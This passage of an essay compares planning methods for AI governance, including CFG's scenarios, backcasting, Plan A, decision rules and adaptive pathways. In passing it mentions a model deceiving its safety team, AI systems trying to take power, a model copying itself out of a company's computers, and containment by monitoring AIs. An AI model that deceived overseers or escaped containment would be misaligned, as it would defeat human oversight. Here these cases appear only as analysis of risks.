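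CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios, not because it thought futures without misuse were unlikely. Someone who read only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

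CFG grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and revised them with comments from 20 experts, none with direct ties to industry. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote an ending for each outcome. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios with two endings each. The last column below, which is not part of CFG's work, applies the scenarios to an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research.

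| Scenario | Main development | Two possible endings | Consequence for an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and investment dries up | AI becomes a useful, ordinary tool, or hackers misuse an open model | Testing the original model is not enough if users can remove its protections |
| Big AI | A few American companies dominate | AI agents bring broad growth, or companies use their power against Europe | Access depends on a handful of companies |
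| Diplomacy | Dangerous incidents lead governments to cooperate | A licensing system makes AI safe, or trust breaks down | Governments may require its tests |
| Arms Race | The United States and China back rival projects | War, or a long standoff | Governments may keep outsiders away from the systems |
| Takeoff | AI rapidly improves itself | AI systems try to take power, or many developers share the advances | A result may be out of date within weeks |

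The evaluator's usual plan, in which a developer grants access and then acts on the result, works best in the Diplomacy scenario. In Plateau, the evaluator would need to study modified versions of a model, and in Arms Race it might need staff with security clearance. The evaluator can act on these conclusions, which makes them more useful than a single probability that the plan will succeed.

CFG's stories include dates, so readers can also check them against events. In Plateau, progress has largely stalled by late 2026, which hasn't happened. A company that planned around Plateau would have had a clear sign that its assumption was failing. Korinek's "business as usual" scenario gives planners no date for such a check.

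### Tabletop exercises

In a written scenario, the author decides what everyone does, whereas in a tabletop exercise, people play the governments and companies and make those decisions themselves. A facilitator describes a situation, such as a leading developer discovering that its newest model has deceived its safety team. The players then choose what to do, often without knowing everything the others know. The facilitator works out the consequences, describes the new situation and asks them to choose again.

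An exercise can test steps that a scenario's writer might take for granted. CFG's Diplomacy scenario requires rival governments to cooperate after an incident. People playing the American and Chinese governments might each suspect the other of exaggerating the incident to slow them down. A group whose plan depends on an agreement between the two would then learn that its plan needs a way for each side to check what the other is doing.

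Exercises are weaker evidence about how often something will happen. If players start an arms race in eight games out of ten, this may be because the facilitator told them that AI would soon be decisive, or because racing is more fun than negotiating. Real leaders also have voters, advisers and much more to lose. A group gets more from an exercise by writing down the moves nobody expected than by counting how often each ending occurs. It could then add those moves to the assumptions it watches.

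### Whether scenarios lead to better decisions

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but it often makes it more convincing, because the events seem to explain each other. In CFG's ending about hackers misusing an open model, a huge training run succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and outsiders remove its protections without weakening the model. Companies then ignore warnings to improve their security, attackers break into thousands of American servers, and the United States, the EU and China ban open release of large models. If each of these six events had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of the first three would be 34 per cent, and the chance of all six would be only 12 per cent.

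A planner should therefore treat the story as one example and plan for the broader possibility that someone makes a dangerous model freely available. A group that plans only for attacks on American servers would be poorly prepared if criminals used the model for fraud instead.

CFG considered giving each scenario a likelihood but chose not to, because it wanted policymakers to discuss every possibility and the decisions that lead to it. This avoids false precision and keeps people from ignoring the less likely futures. But readers may assume that five scenarios of similar length are about equally likely. An organisation that can fund only one project can't prepare for all five, so it will still have to judge how likely each one is.

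Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting, and acknowledges that if a strategy works in only some scenarios, planners have to decide which are more likely. They can at least use the scenarios to work out what to forecast. The invented fellowship, for example, only needs to forecast whether AGI will arrive before its graduates can lead projects, not the exact year.

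Scenarios can also repeat the errors of the forecasts behind them. Convergence Analysis makes this criticism of Kilian and colleagues, whose four scenarios are only as reliable as the ratings they collected. Their participants thought AGI much more likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years than in under 20, and the only scenario with an earlier date was the one they thought least likely. If they underestimated the speed of AI progress, as forecasters in the 2022 tournament did with benchmarks, the mistake affects the whole set. Planners can reduce this problem by including at least one scenario that most of their experts consider wrong.

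The hardest objection to answer is that little evidence shows scenario planning improves decisions. Convergence Analysis bases much of its case on the weakness of forecasts, but scenarios may be no better. CFG asked its experts whether the scenarios were plausible and what they left out. The answers can help improve the scenarios, but they don't show whether a minister who reads them will make better policy.

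In research on premortems, imagining failure made people less overconfident but did not improve their results. Scenario planning also asks people to imagine futures they do not expect, so it could have the same limitation. A funder could test this by giving a randomly chosen half of its grantees help with scenario planning, then checking a year later which group had changed its plans. It could also ask reviewers who did not know which grantees had received the help whether the changes were wise. This test would produce results without waiting for a catastrophe, although the reviewers would be judging the plans and not the outcomes.

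## Working backwards from a good outcome

An organisation can use scenario planning to test how its plan would do in several futures, but not to choose which of those futures to aim for. Backcasting starts with that choice. Planners describe a future they want, identify what must be true just before it, and keep working backwards this way until they reach the present. They then ask whether each step is feasible and who would have to make it happen.

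In *Backcasting*, an essay on running such exercises, Karl Schroeder credits the Canadian researcher John Robinson with first describing the method in 1982. Robinson developed it for energy policy, and subtitled a 1990 paper on it "a recipe for people who hate to predict". A forecaster who sees electricity demand growing by 3 per cent a year will tell a government to expect demand to double within 24 years. A backcaster might start from a country that uses no more electricity in 24 years than it does today, and work out what buildings, appliances and prices it would need along the way.

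*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for preferring to work backwards. First, people who ask what is most likely to happen can forget to ask what they would like to happen. Second, the number of possible futures multiplies as planners look further ahead. Three possible developments at each of five stages produce 243 futures, but planners working backwards need to consider only the routes that end at the goal. Scenario planners also consider only a few futures, but they include bad ones.

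### A backcast with one hopeful step

Suppose a policy institute's goal is that by 2040 nobody can train a dangerously capable AI system without permission from independent inspectors. The institute works backwards from that goal, so the table starts with the goal and ends with the present.

| Date | What must be true | Who could bring it about | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Every country with enough chips to train a dangerous system requires a licence and admits inspectors | Governments | This is the goal |
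| 2037 | Inspectors have worked in the United States and China for a year under a signed agreement | The two governments | Yes, if both want it |
| 2034 | Both governments believe an agreement is safer for them than trying to win the race | Nobody in particular | **Hope** |
| 2031 | Inspectors can tell what a data centre is training without learning trade secrets | Engineers with research funding | Probably |
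| 2029 | Chip makers report who buys large numbers of chips | Legislators in a few countries | Probably, against opposition |
| 2027 | The institute has a draft reporting law and engineers have a prototype to test | The institute and its partners | Yes |

The earlier steps make an agreement easier to enforce, but none of them makes either government want one, so in 2034 the institute can only hope that they agree. It could add work aimed at that step, such as joint experiments in which American and Chinese scientists observe the same dangerous behaviour. It could also prepare for the step to fail, or choose a goal that fewer governments have to accept. An institute that planned forwards from 2027 might have assumed that the chip law would lead to an international agreement, and missed the gap.

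People can also skip the difficult step when they work backwards. Schroeder has led backcasting sessions at conferences and calls them "usually a recipe for chaos". Groups disagree about what success means, use the same words for different things and leap over steps. In one of his examples, a group's members are conspiring in a beer hall one year and seizing power the next. When he tried to backcast from a world of secure democracies, he found no single necessary order for the changes and concluded that people would have to start on at least five of them at once. A column of dates can therefore make a plan look more sequential than it is. In the table above, for example, the chip law and the inspection equipment could come in either order.

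### Theories of victory

Convergence Analysis argues that people in AI governance should aim for existential security, a state in which the risk from AI is negligible indefinitely, or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. In the group's view, a theory of victory has to end in such a state. "Avoiding an AI catastrophe" is a poor goal to work backwards from, because it doesn't describe what the world would look like.

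The group compares this to learning chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one arrangement of pieces that works against most opponents than to study each opening trap separately. A positive goal also helps people notice when their efforts conflict. For example, someone worried about criminals may want a few companies to restrict access to their models, while someone worried about those companies' power may want everyone to have the models. Each position is a reasonable response to one danger, but anyone describing a safe world must say how it deals with both dangers.

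Convergence Analysis wants the end state to be sustainable and to leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy must be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow. It must also guide action, so it can't rely on the chance that an unexpected technical barrier will halt AI progress for good. The theory should also work across different scenarios, which may require separate strategies for fast and slow AI progress.

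Some well-known success stories don't help an organisation decide what to do. *What Success Looks Like* (Hobbhahn et al., 2022) describes several ways the arrival of advanced AI could go well. In some of them, alignment turns out to be much easier than expected, or developers get it right by chance. Others give people more to work on, such as regulation after a serious accident, cooperation led by the United States and China, or a safety project on the scale of the Apollo programme. An organisation can draft laws now for use after an accident, but if alignment turned out to be easy, it would mostly just have less to do.

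Sustainability is the most demanding criterion. In the long run, it matters more that the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe keeps falling than that it starts low. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the total risk is about 63 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never exceeds 2 per cent. Even if the risk starts at 10 per cent, halving it every year keeps the total to about 19 per cent.

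Convergence Analysis suggests that the average time before failure should be at least several hundred years. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives an average of 100 years, which is too short. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent gives 1,000 years, which is long enough, though it still means a risk of nearly 10 per cent per century. The group thinks nuclear deterrence also falls short of this standard, since it works only while the people in charge of the weapons behave rationally.

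It discusses three possible theories of victory for AI without choosing between them. The first is a moratorium, an international halt to AI development beyond some threshold. PauseAI's plan, which also works back from a halt, is a temporary version of this. A moratorium meets the sustainability criterion for as long as it holds, but it becomes harder to maintain as algorithms improve, because developers need less computing power to train the same system. A permanent halt might eventually require controlling ordinary computers as well as data centres.

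In the second theory, whoever first builds a controllable and very powerful AI system uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Convergence Analysis calls this an "AI leviathan" and compares it to a proposal by the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Soon after the bombing of Hiroshima, Russell suggested that America use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to force disarmament on other countries, through war if necessary. The theory is strong on sustainability because an AI leviathan would make enforcement much easier, but it is weak on leaving options open because it might be impossible to correct a mistake made by the system's designers.

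The third theory is defensive acceleration, a term introduced by Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments and developers would promote technologies that help defenders, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics, until defence stayed permanently ahead of attack. This theory closes off the fewest options, but companies have little reason to favour defence unless governments pay them to, and people often can't tell beforehand whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. Convergence Analysis thinks defensive acceleration might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

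### The RAND workshop of June 2024

Lempert and colleagues describe a one-day trial of backcasting for AI, which RAND and the Long Run Institute held in Washington on 12 June 2024. The organisers worried that people would struggle to imagine how different AI might make society, so they combined backcasting with history. The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to one of the organisers.

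The participants split into two groups, and each group received a description of a good world in 2045. In "Rising Choir", robots do more than 95 per cent of daily tasks, and an open-source AI tool collects billions of people's opinions so that they can govern themselves directly. In "The Singularis", people with and without AI enhancements live in harmony, and everyone works ten hours a week. Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 about how the world got there. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed the groups' spokespeople as if they were the authors.

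The Singularis group produced the clearer path. In it, patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants as treatment, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually begin to give people new abilities as well as restore their health. The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. Its members doubted, for instance, that a decentralised opinion tool would give enough weight to experts.

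Over lunch the organisers presented three historical cases, on workers displaced by machines, investment booms and crashes, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In the afternoon the groups talked more about institutions, asking whether twentieth-century arrangements would still work and how a government could regulate AI when large companies had most of the expertise. In the final session, participants favoured new approaches to competition law, more flexible regulation, and international cooperation.

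Lempert and colleagues think the history widened the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate its effect. The groups had also spent the morning getting used to their scenarios, so the afternoon might have gone better even without the history. Lempert and colleagues suggest that future organisers test this by comparing workshops with and without it. The policy conclusions are sensible but general, and a panel on AI regulation could have reached them without imagining 2045.

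The chosen end states also limited what the exercise could contribute to AI safety. The organisers set existential risk aside. In Rising Choir, regulation and technical limits have kept AI from becoming generally intelligent, and in The Singularis, the risk of an AI disaster remains one of society's problems. Participants therefore never had to explain how the world had become safe. They also had to defend futures that other people had written, and Lempert and colleagues recommend letting participants write their own next time.

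### A checklist for one developer

In September 2024, Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to a single company in *The Checklist*. It set out what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would need to achieve for the arrival of superhuman AI to go well. Bowman divided the work into three periods. In the first, which had already begun, models were not yet as capable as people in general, and the company had to prepare. In the second, models would be roughly as capable as people and would do much of the safety research. In the third, they would be broadly superhuman.

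Bowman gave the company no tasks for the third period. He expected that by then it would have made its most important decisions and governments would be heavily involved. Read backwards, his argument is that a developer can make superhuman systems safe only if AI has already sped up safety research, that this requires models people can trust to do the research, and that people must first work out how to trust them.

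The preparations included staying close to the frontier of AI development, since a company without leading models can't study them. This also creates a risk, because a safety-minded company that keeps up with its rivals puts more pressure on them. *The Checklist* was a plan for one developer and barely covered how the others would come to behave well, so it was only part of a theory of victory.

### Plan A

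*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, sets out a plan for the whole world. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which the default outcome is human extinction. It calls the new scenario "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave as the group thinks they really would.

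| Period | What happens | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| About 2029 | The United States proposes joint regulation of AI and China accepts | Both governments think a race would be worse |
| The following years | Inspectors trace existing chips, monitor the data centres that use them and control where new chips go | Inspectors can find about 98.5 per cent of the chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train better models under a limit that both countries raise together | Companies and governments gain little from secret work |
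| From about 2035 | AI abilities almost stop improving at the level of top human experts, and AI systems research alignment | People can contain systems they do not fully trust |
| About 2040 | AI systems receive final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows | The systems really are aligned |

Companies stay private but must publish their algorithms, a rule the group calls "total research transparency". They do not publish the trained models, because a secret project could use them to catch up and anyone could remove the models' protections. During the near-total pause, safety depends on containment. Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. After the handover, human governments still make everyday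 policy, but an aligned system could refuse an unjustified order to launch nuclear weapons.

The group also considers Plan S, in which the world stops developing more capable AI. It has some sympathy for this but expects such an agreement to break down. Alexander points out that the nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades, while the 2015 agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips are another reason to hurry. The group estimates that a country using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms also improve, so dangerous training may eventually need only equipment a university could afford.

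The argument for Plan A requires an agreement that is too fragile for a long halt but strong enough to last the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. If, to use invented figures, the agreement has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 72 per cent chance of lasting until 2040 but only a 22 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, so it makes sense to finish the work by 2040. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the agreement has only a 31 per cent chance of lasting until 2040, and Plan A will probably fail too.

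### Criticisms of Plan A and the replies

Plan A's most hopeful step is its first, in which an American president has to propose the agreement. The group assumes that one does. It expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, according to *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, an unofficial guide, but does not explain how a president would overcome it. One reader of the announcement asked why an American government that considered AI so dangerous wouldn't take over the companies instead. The group can reasonably answer that a recommendation has to assume somebody follows it, but an organisation deciding what to do this year needs to know how to make a president more likely to propose the agreement.

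The group also argues that China has reason to agree because it is behind, and a slowdown that preserves a balance would suit it better than losing the race. China would also gain little by cheating, the group argues, because a secret project would have less than a 10 per cent chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that slowing America down could be worthwhile in itself, so China might sign the agreement and run a secret project anyway. This is a good objection, because a project with a small chance of success can still be attractive if the consequences of getting caught are minor. The agreement would therefore need penalties as well as inspectors.

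Under Plan A, China would build its new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, so that both would lose them if the agreement collapsed. Each country could threaten the other's computers, and the owner would destroy them to keep its rival from taking them. This is meant to answer the critic Tom Davidson, who worries that the plan allows a huge increase in computing power during the agreement. If the agreement failed and the data centres survived, developers could resume the race with far more hardware than they had in 2029. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building the data centres is wise only if rapid progress brings large benefits, inspections are reliable and the threat of destruction works.

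Séb Krier argued that making a detailed plan in advance locks in disputed assumptions and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group replied that a slowdown gives the world ten more years to experiment, and that total research transparency lets outsiders learn from the results. This reply is convincing for AI safety methods, which developers could test more thoroughly with more time, but less so for the agreement itself, because two governments that distrust each other would find it hard to renegotiate terms that turned out to be wrong.

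Krier also feared that governments would use the monitoring system for repression. He thought its designers had worked out how to detect countries that break the agreement, but not how to prevent governments from abusing the system. The group answered that an American president can already take control of an AI company or block its sales, and that transparency would let the public and other countries see what only the government can see now. But a government that has to take unusual steps to inspect a data centre may do so less often than one with permanent equipment inside. Transparency would help people notice abuse, but they would still need courts or elections to stop it. On a smaller point, the group conceded that it does not like its own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion and would welcome a better one.

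The economic forecasts are easier to criticise. In the scenario, the American government pays every citizen a yearly dividend, which Alexander says rises from 25,000 dollars in 2033 to 1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices, a 64-fold increase. Zvi Mowshowitz, whose *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects and answers objections, thinks the forecasts are too optimistic but believes the plan would still work if growth were much slower. The inspections probably would, but public support might be harder to keep, since the group says it expects voters to accept Plan A over a full halt partly because of the generous payments.

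Nate Soares, who also objected to Carlsmith's estimate, doubts that the alignment research would succeed. He expects people working with AI systems to settle on wrong answers and press ahead when they should stop. He still sees some hope in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. According to the unofficial summary, if companies must share their algorithms, they have less reason to pay for research, including the alignment research on which the rest of the plan depends. A government could fund that research, but the plan would then need another decade-long public commitment.

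Hobbhahn first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right, but then decided that this reflected the difficulty of the problem and that Plan A was the best plan available. If each of the five rows in the table had a 70 per cent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole plan would have a 17 per cent chance. That would be a poor result for a bednet charity, but someone who gives every alternative a 5 per cent chance should still prefer Plan A. However, the group's defenders often compare Plan A only with the present race, which leaves open whether it is better than Plan S.

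### Whether the field needs one plan

Alexander says one purpose of Plan A is to set a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or weakening safety rules, people can ask where the proposal leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A. Neither this use of Plan A nor Convergence Analysis's call for organisations to publish their theories of victory requires everyone to adopt the same plan.

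Krier prefers the trial and error that societies have usually relied on to deal with new technology, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biological weapons. He regards Plan A as evidence that AI safety has become a monoculture. The group quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything, and says that writing the scenario exposed contradictions between ideas that sounded good separately. This is a strong reason for several groups to write detailed plans. If everyone followed one plan and its main assumption failed, nobody would have prepared an alternative.

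A shared plan also needs a shared goal. RAND researchers ran a backcasting study on ending road deaths in the United States with people who were already committed to that goal. People have no such shared goal for AI. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds Plan A implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, and someone who holds that view has no reason to support a slowdown. Some people who do fear superintelligence would consider it a defeat to give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons. A few AI researchers would welcome a future in which AI replaces people.

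Lempert and colleagues argue that people with different ideal futures can still use backcasting to look for early policies that suit many of them. For example, Plans A and S both require someone to find the chips, watch the data centres and give each government proof that the other is complying. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, thinks verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal even if governments carried out the rest badly. Supporters of the two plans could therefore develop inspection equipment together. By the time an agreement took effect, they would have to settle whether data centre construction should continue, because each new data centre would make a later halt harder to enforce.

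## Choosing actions that hold up across scenarios

Developing inspection equipment would help under both Plan A and Plan S, but most choices are harder. An action that does a lot of good in one scenario may do very little in another, so people who disagree about which scenario is more likely will favour different actions. Decision theorists have several rules for choosing in this situation, but the rules do not always lead to the same choice.

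### Three rules and one table

Suppose a foundation can fund one of three projects. A research group wants to develop a method for making models safer. A policy group wants a law that forces developers to use such methods. A testing group wants to build tests that developers could adopt now and regulators could require later, so it is a hedge between the other two. The foundation scores how much good each project would do in three scenarios, which differ in how readily developers adopt safety methods. All the figures are invented.

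| Project | Willing developers | Thrifty developers (cheap methods only) | Resistant developers (only what the law requires) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research bet | 9 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Policy bet | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Hedge | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A foundation that trusts its probabilities can use expected value, multiplying each score by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. If it gives willing developers a probability of 0.5, thrifty ones 0.2 and resistant ones 0.3, the research bet is worth 5.8, the hedge 5.5 and the policy bet 4.4, so it should fund the research.

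Minimax regret doesn't require assigning probabilities to the scenarios. A project's regret in a scenario is the difference between its score and the best project's score in that scenario. If developers are resistant, the research bet scores 1 and the policy bet scores 8, so the research bet's regret is 7. The rule selects the project whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the hedge.

Satisficing means choosing something that is good enough in most scenarios. If the foundation sets a pass mark of 5, the hedge passes in all three scenarios and each bet passes in two. If it sets the mark at 6, each project passes in only one, so the rule no longer helps the foundation choose between them.

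How much these disagreements matter depends on how sure the foundation is of its probabilities. Suppose it keeps the probability of thrifty developers at 0.2 and varies the other two. The hedge has the highest expected value only if the probability of willing developers is between about 0.34 and 0.46. The research bet is best above that range, and the policy bet is best below it. But the hedge never falls more than 2.4 points behind the best project, while either bet can fall 5.6 points behind. A foundation that can't tell whether the probability of willing developers is 0.2 or 0.6 therefore has a good reason to choose the hedge, but one that is confident it is above 0.5 doesn't.

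Adding an option that minimax regret does not select can, strangely, change which of the other options it selects. Suppose the foundation also considers a campaign for a halt, which would score 14 if developers are resistant and 0 if they are willing or thrifty. The hedge now falls 9 points short of the best option if developers are resistant, and the campaign falls 9 points short if they are willing. The policy bet never falls more than 7 points short, so the rule now selects it instead of the hedge.

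Robust satisficing, the rule of doing well enough across many futures, is sensitive to how planners divide up those futures. If the foundation split "resistant developers" into two scenarios, one for companies that ignore safety and one for companies that lobby against it, the policy bet might pass in three scenarios out of four and the research bet in only two, even though neither project had changed. Counting scenarios gives each one the same weight, which is hard to defend for someone who claims to have no probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss two challenges to robust satisficing as a basis for long-term policy. They address both philosophers and engineers, because engineers already use the rule.

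None of the three rules is best in every case, but the foundation can still benefit from applying all of them. A project that ranks first under all three is a safe choice. If the rules favour different projects, the foundation can see which judgement it needs to examine.

### Robust Decision Making

A foundation can compare three projects in three scenarios by hand. Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, uses a computer to compare plans in hundreds or thousands of futures. The aim is to find a plan that does well compared with its alternatives in most of them, even if it is the best in none. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that when surprises are certain, experts who base their advice on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

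For example, a policy institute might propose that developers should need a licence to train any AI model above a fixed amount of computing power. It would first agree with the people affected on what the law should achieve, which alternatives they would consider and what they are uncertain about. The uncertainties might be how fast algorithms improve, how much training moves abroad and how quickly parliament can amend the law. Analysts would then write a simple computer model that connects the aims, alternatives and uncertainties.

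Next, the analysts run the proposal through 1,000 combinations of those uncertainties. In 300 of them, the law fails because somebody trains a dangerous model without needing a licence. A search algorithm then looks for a short description that fits most of these failures. It finds that they tend to occur when AI algorithms at least double in efficiency every year and parliament takes more than three years to change the threshold. Of the 320 futures that meet both conditions, the law fails in 256, which is about 85 per cent of all the failures. The law is therefore vulnerable mainly to parliament updating the threshold too slowly to keep up with algorithmic progress.

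To improve the plan, the institute then tests a version that lets the regulator lower the threshold every year. This version fails in only 90 futures, and in most of those, training moves abroad. Companies would find the rules less predictable, so the institute has to weigh that drawback against the reduction in failures. It can then test a third version, which might include an agreement with other countries.

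The analysts chose the 1,000 futures for their variety, not their likelihood, so the 300 failures do not mean that the original law has a 30 per cent chance of failing. They use probabilities only at the end, in a form that is easier to agree on. Suppose the yearly review loses the equivalent of 2 points in every future and gains 10 points in those where a fixed threshold would fail. The review is then worth having if the chance of such a future is above 20 per cent. Two people who put that chance at 30 and 80 per cent can therefore support the same law without resolving their disagreement.

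Governments have used the method mostly for water, energy and climate. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how seven American states used it together to find ways to make the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable. The resulting strategies included near-term decisions and guidance on how to change them later.

AI policy is harder to model than a water supply. Engineers know how much water a reservoir holds and how much a city uses, but nobody has an equally reliable model of how a government would react to a dangerous AI system. Simulating 10,000 futures instead of 1,000 does not reduce structural uncertainty, because every run uses the same model.

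Analysts also have to decide which futures to include, and they can make any plan look fragile by including enough extreme ones. In an online discussion of *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, its author accepted that the choice can be arbitrary and that very unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, but argued that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios and that the approach is still better than the usual one. This defence is reasonable, provided analysts publish their choice of scenarios so that others can try a different one.

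### Adaptive pathways

A plan can also be robust because its owners know when and how to change it. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that grew out of Dutch flood planning, planners first identify the conditions under which a policy would stop working, called its tipping point. For example, a sea wall might protect a town until the sea has risen by one metre. Planners use scenarios only to estimate when that will happen, so a new climate forecast changes the date but not the rest of the plan.

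The planners then find the tipping point of each alternative and map the possible sequences of actions, much as a metro map shows where passengers can change lines. They choose a first action and any cheap measures that keep later options open, such as not building houses where a bigger wall would go. Finally, they choose the signposts they will use to decide when to prepare the next action.

The signal to act has to come well before the tipping point. If the tipping point is a sea-level rise of 1 metre, the sea is rising by 2 centimetres a year and a new barrier takes 15 years to build, work must start when the sea has risen by 70 centimetres, because it will rise another 30 during construction.

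A government could plan its AI rules in the same way. The times in this table are invented.

| Current policy | Tipping point | Next policy and preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Developers allow tests before release voluntarily | A leading developer refuses access | A law that requires tests, two years |
| The law requires tests before release | A model can do serious harm while only its developer is using it | Licences and inspections for training, three years |
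| Developers need licences for large training runs | Dangerous training needs too little computing power for inspectors to notice | Stronger defences against misuse, five years |

If models might become dangerous in internal use within two years, the government has to start preparing inspections now, even though voluntary tests still seem to be working. It also has to avoid steps that rule out later ones. For example, a testing law that promised developers no further rules for ten years might pass more easily, but it would prevent the government from adding rules when it reached the second tipping point.

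In *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (2024), Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues reviewed 238 papers and concluded that planners have applied adaptive pathways widely and are moving from theory to practice. They report difficulties when plans involve many actors with different values, and when institutions are poor at long-term planning and funding. To judge whether the approach had improved decisions, they relied mostly on their own experience and on planning documents. Haasnoot helped create the method, so their assessment is useful testimony from practitioners but not an independent test.

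The Dutch planners also have an advantage over AI planners, because anyone can measure the height of the sea, while companies and governments have reasons to keep their most advanced AI systems secret. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a 2026 proposal for using these methods in AI governance, warns that when everyone keeps information secret for as long as possible, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to react. An organisation then has to prepare for many events that will never happen, which is expensive.

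### Uses in AI policy so far

That proposal's author knew of nobody using such models in AI governance. An earlier series of articles, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, had introduced the tools to AI governance researchers and explained how they might apply them. The 2026 proposal goes further by suggesting a shared model that think tanks could adapt, or a consultancy that would adapt it for them. Its example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. China might blockade the island or invade it, the chip factories might or might not survive, and the American government might have stockpiled chips or done nothing. Each combination calls for a different response, and there are too many combinations to plan for by hand.

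The largest practical obstacle, noted in the proposal, is that most think tanks may not have the staff or time to take part. A small organisation that spends six months on a model may miss the policy debate the model was meant to inform.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* seems to be the closest anyone has come to a real application, although it does not use computer simulation. CFG started with more than forty policies for Europe and asked evaluators to rate how urgent, politically achievable and difficult each one was, and how well it would do in CFG's five scenarios, from Plateau to Takeoff. The evaluators also said how confident they were in each policy and chose their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty that did well across the scenarios and flagged any that three or more evaluators thought could do significant harm in a particular scenario.

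CFG marks six of the twenty as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and funding basic research on AI safety. Another is a unified European capital market, which CFG rates as critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios but less urgent in Plateau. CFG also considers this policy difficult and politically unlikely. A policy can therefore hold up in every AI scenario and still fail because the EU's 27 governments won't agree to it.

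CFG was looking for policies that strengthen Europe's position, and someone with a different goal would have chosen different ones. For example, building more data centres in Europe helps European companies in all five scenarios, but someone who mainly fears a race to build superintelligence might object to it in most of them. A policy is robust only in achieving a particular goal, so calling it "robust" means little without naming that goal.

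CFG also warns governments against picking individual policies from its list, because many depend on each other. For example, a proposed European AI laboratory modelled on CERN would need the computing power that another policy is meant to provide. This weakens the claim that each policy is robust. If the laboratory works only when governments also build the data centres, its success depends on a political condition as well as on how AI develops, and none of the five scenarios tests that condition.

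In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) recommends that developers use Robust Decision Making in their safety policies. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing accidents and say little about how companies, governments and others would coordinate a response if prevention failed. People who disagree about the probability of an accident can still say what they would do after one.

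Mengesha therefore proposes a public register of responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as a cloud provider planning to wait for instructions from the government while the government plans to wait for a report from the developer. Nobody would then act, even though each plan could look sensible on its own.

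Companies could fill the register with promises they don't intend to keep, so Mengesha suggests that they post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha says companies would resist because written triggers limit their managers' freedom, and because a company bears the full cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit. The register is only a proposal, and a voluntary version would probably attract the companies that need it least.

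### Nine strategic visions

Policy groups also disagree about their goals, which makes it harder to say which actions would be robust. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for objectives that people with different aims could share. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine strategic visions, or high-level views of how the world could safely get through the arrival of powerful AI. They judge each vision by its feasibility and by how well it deals with three dangers: misaligned AI systems taking power, competition over AI leading to war, and a small group using AI to take control.

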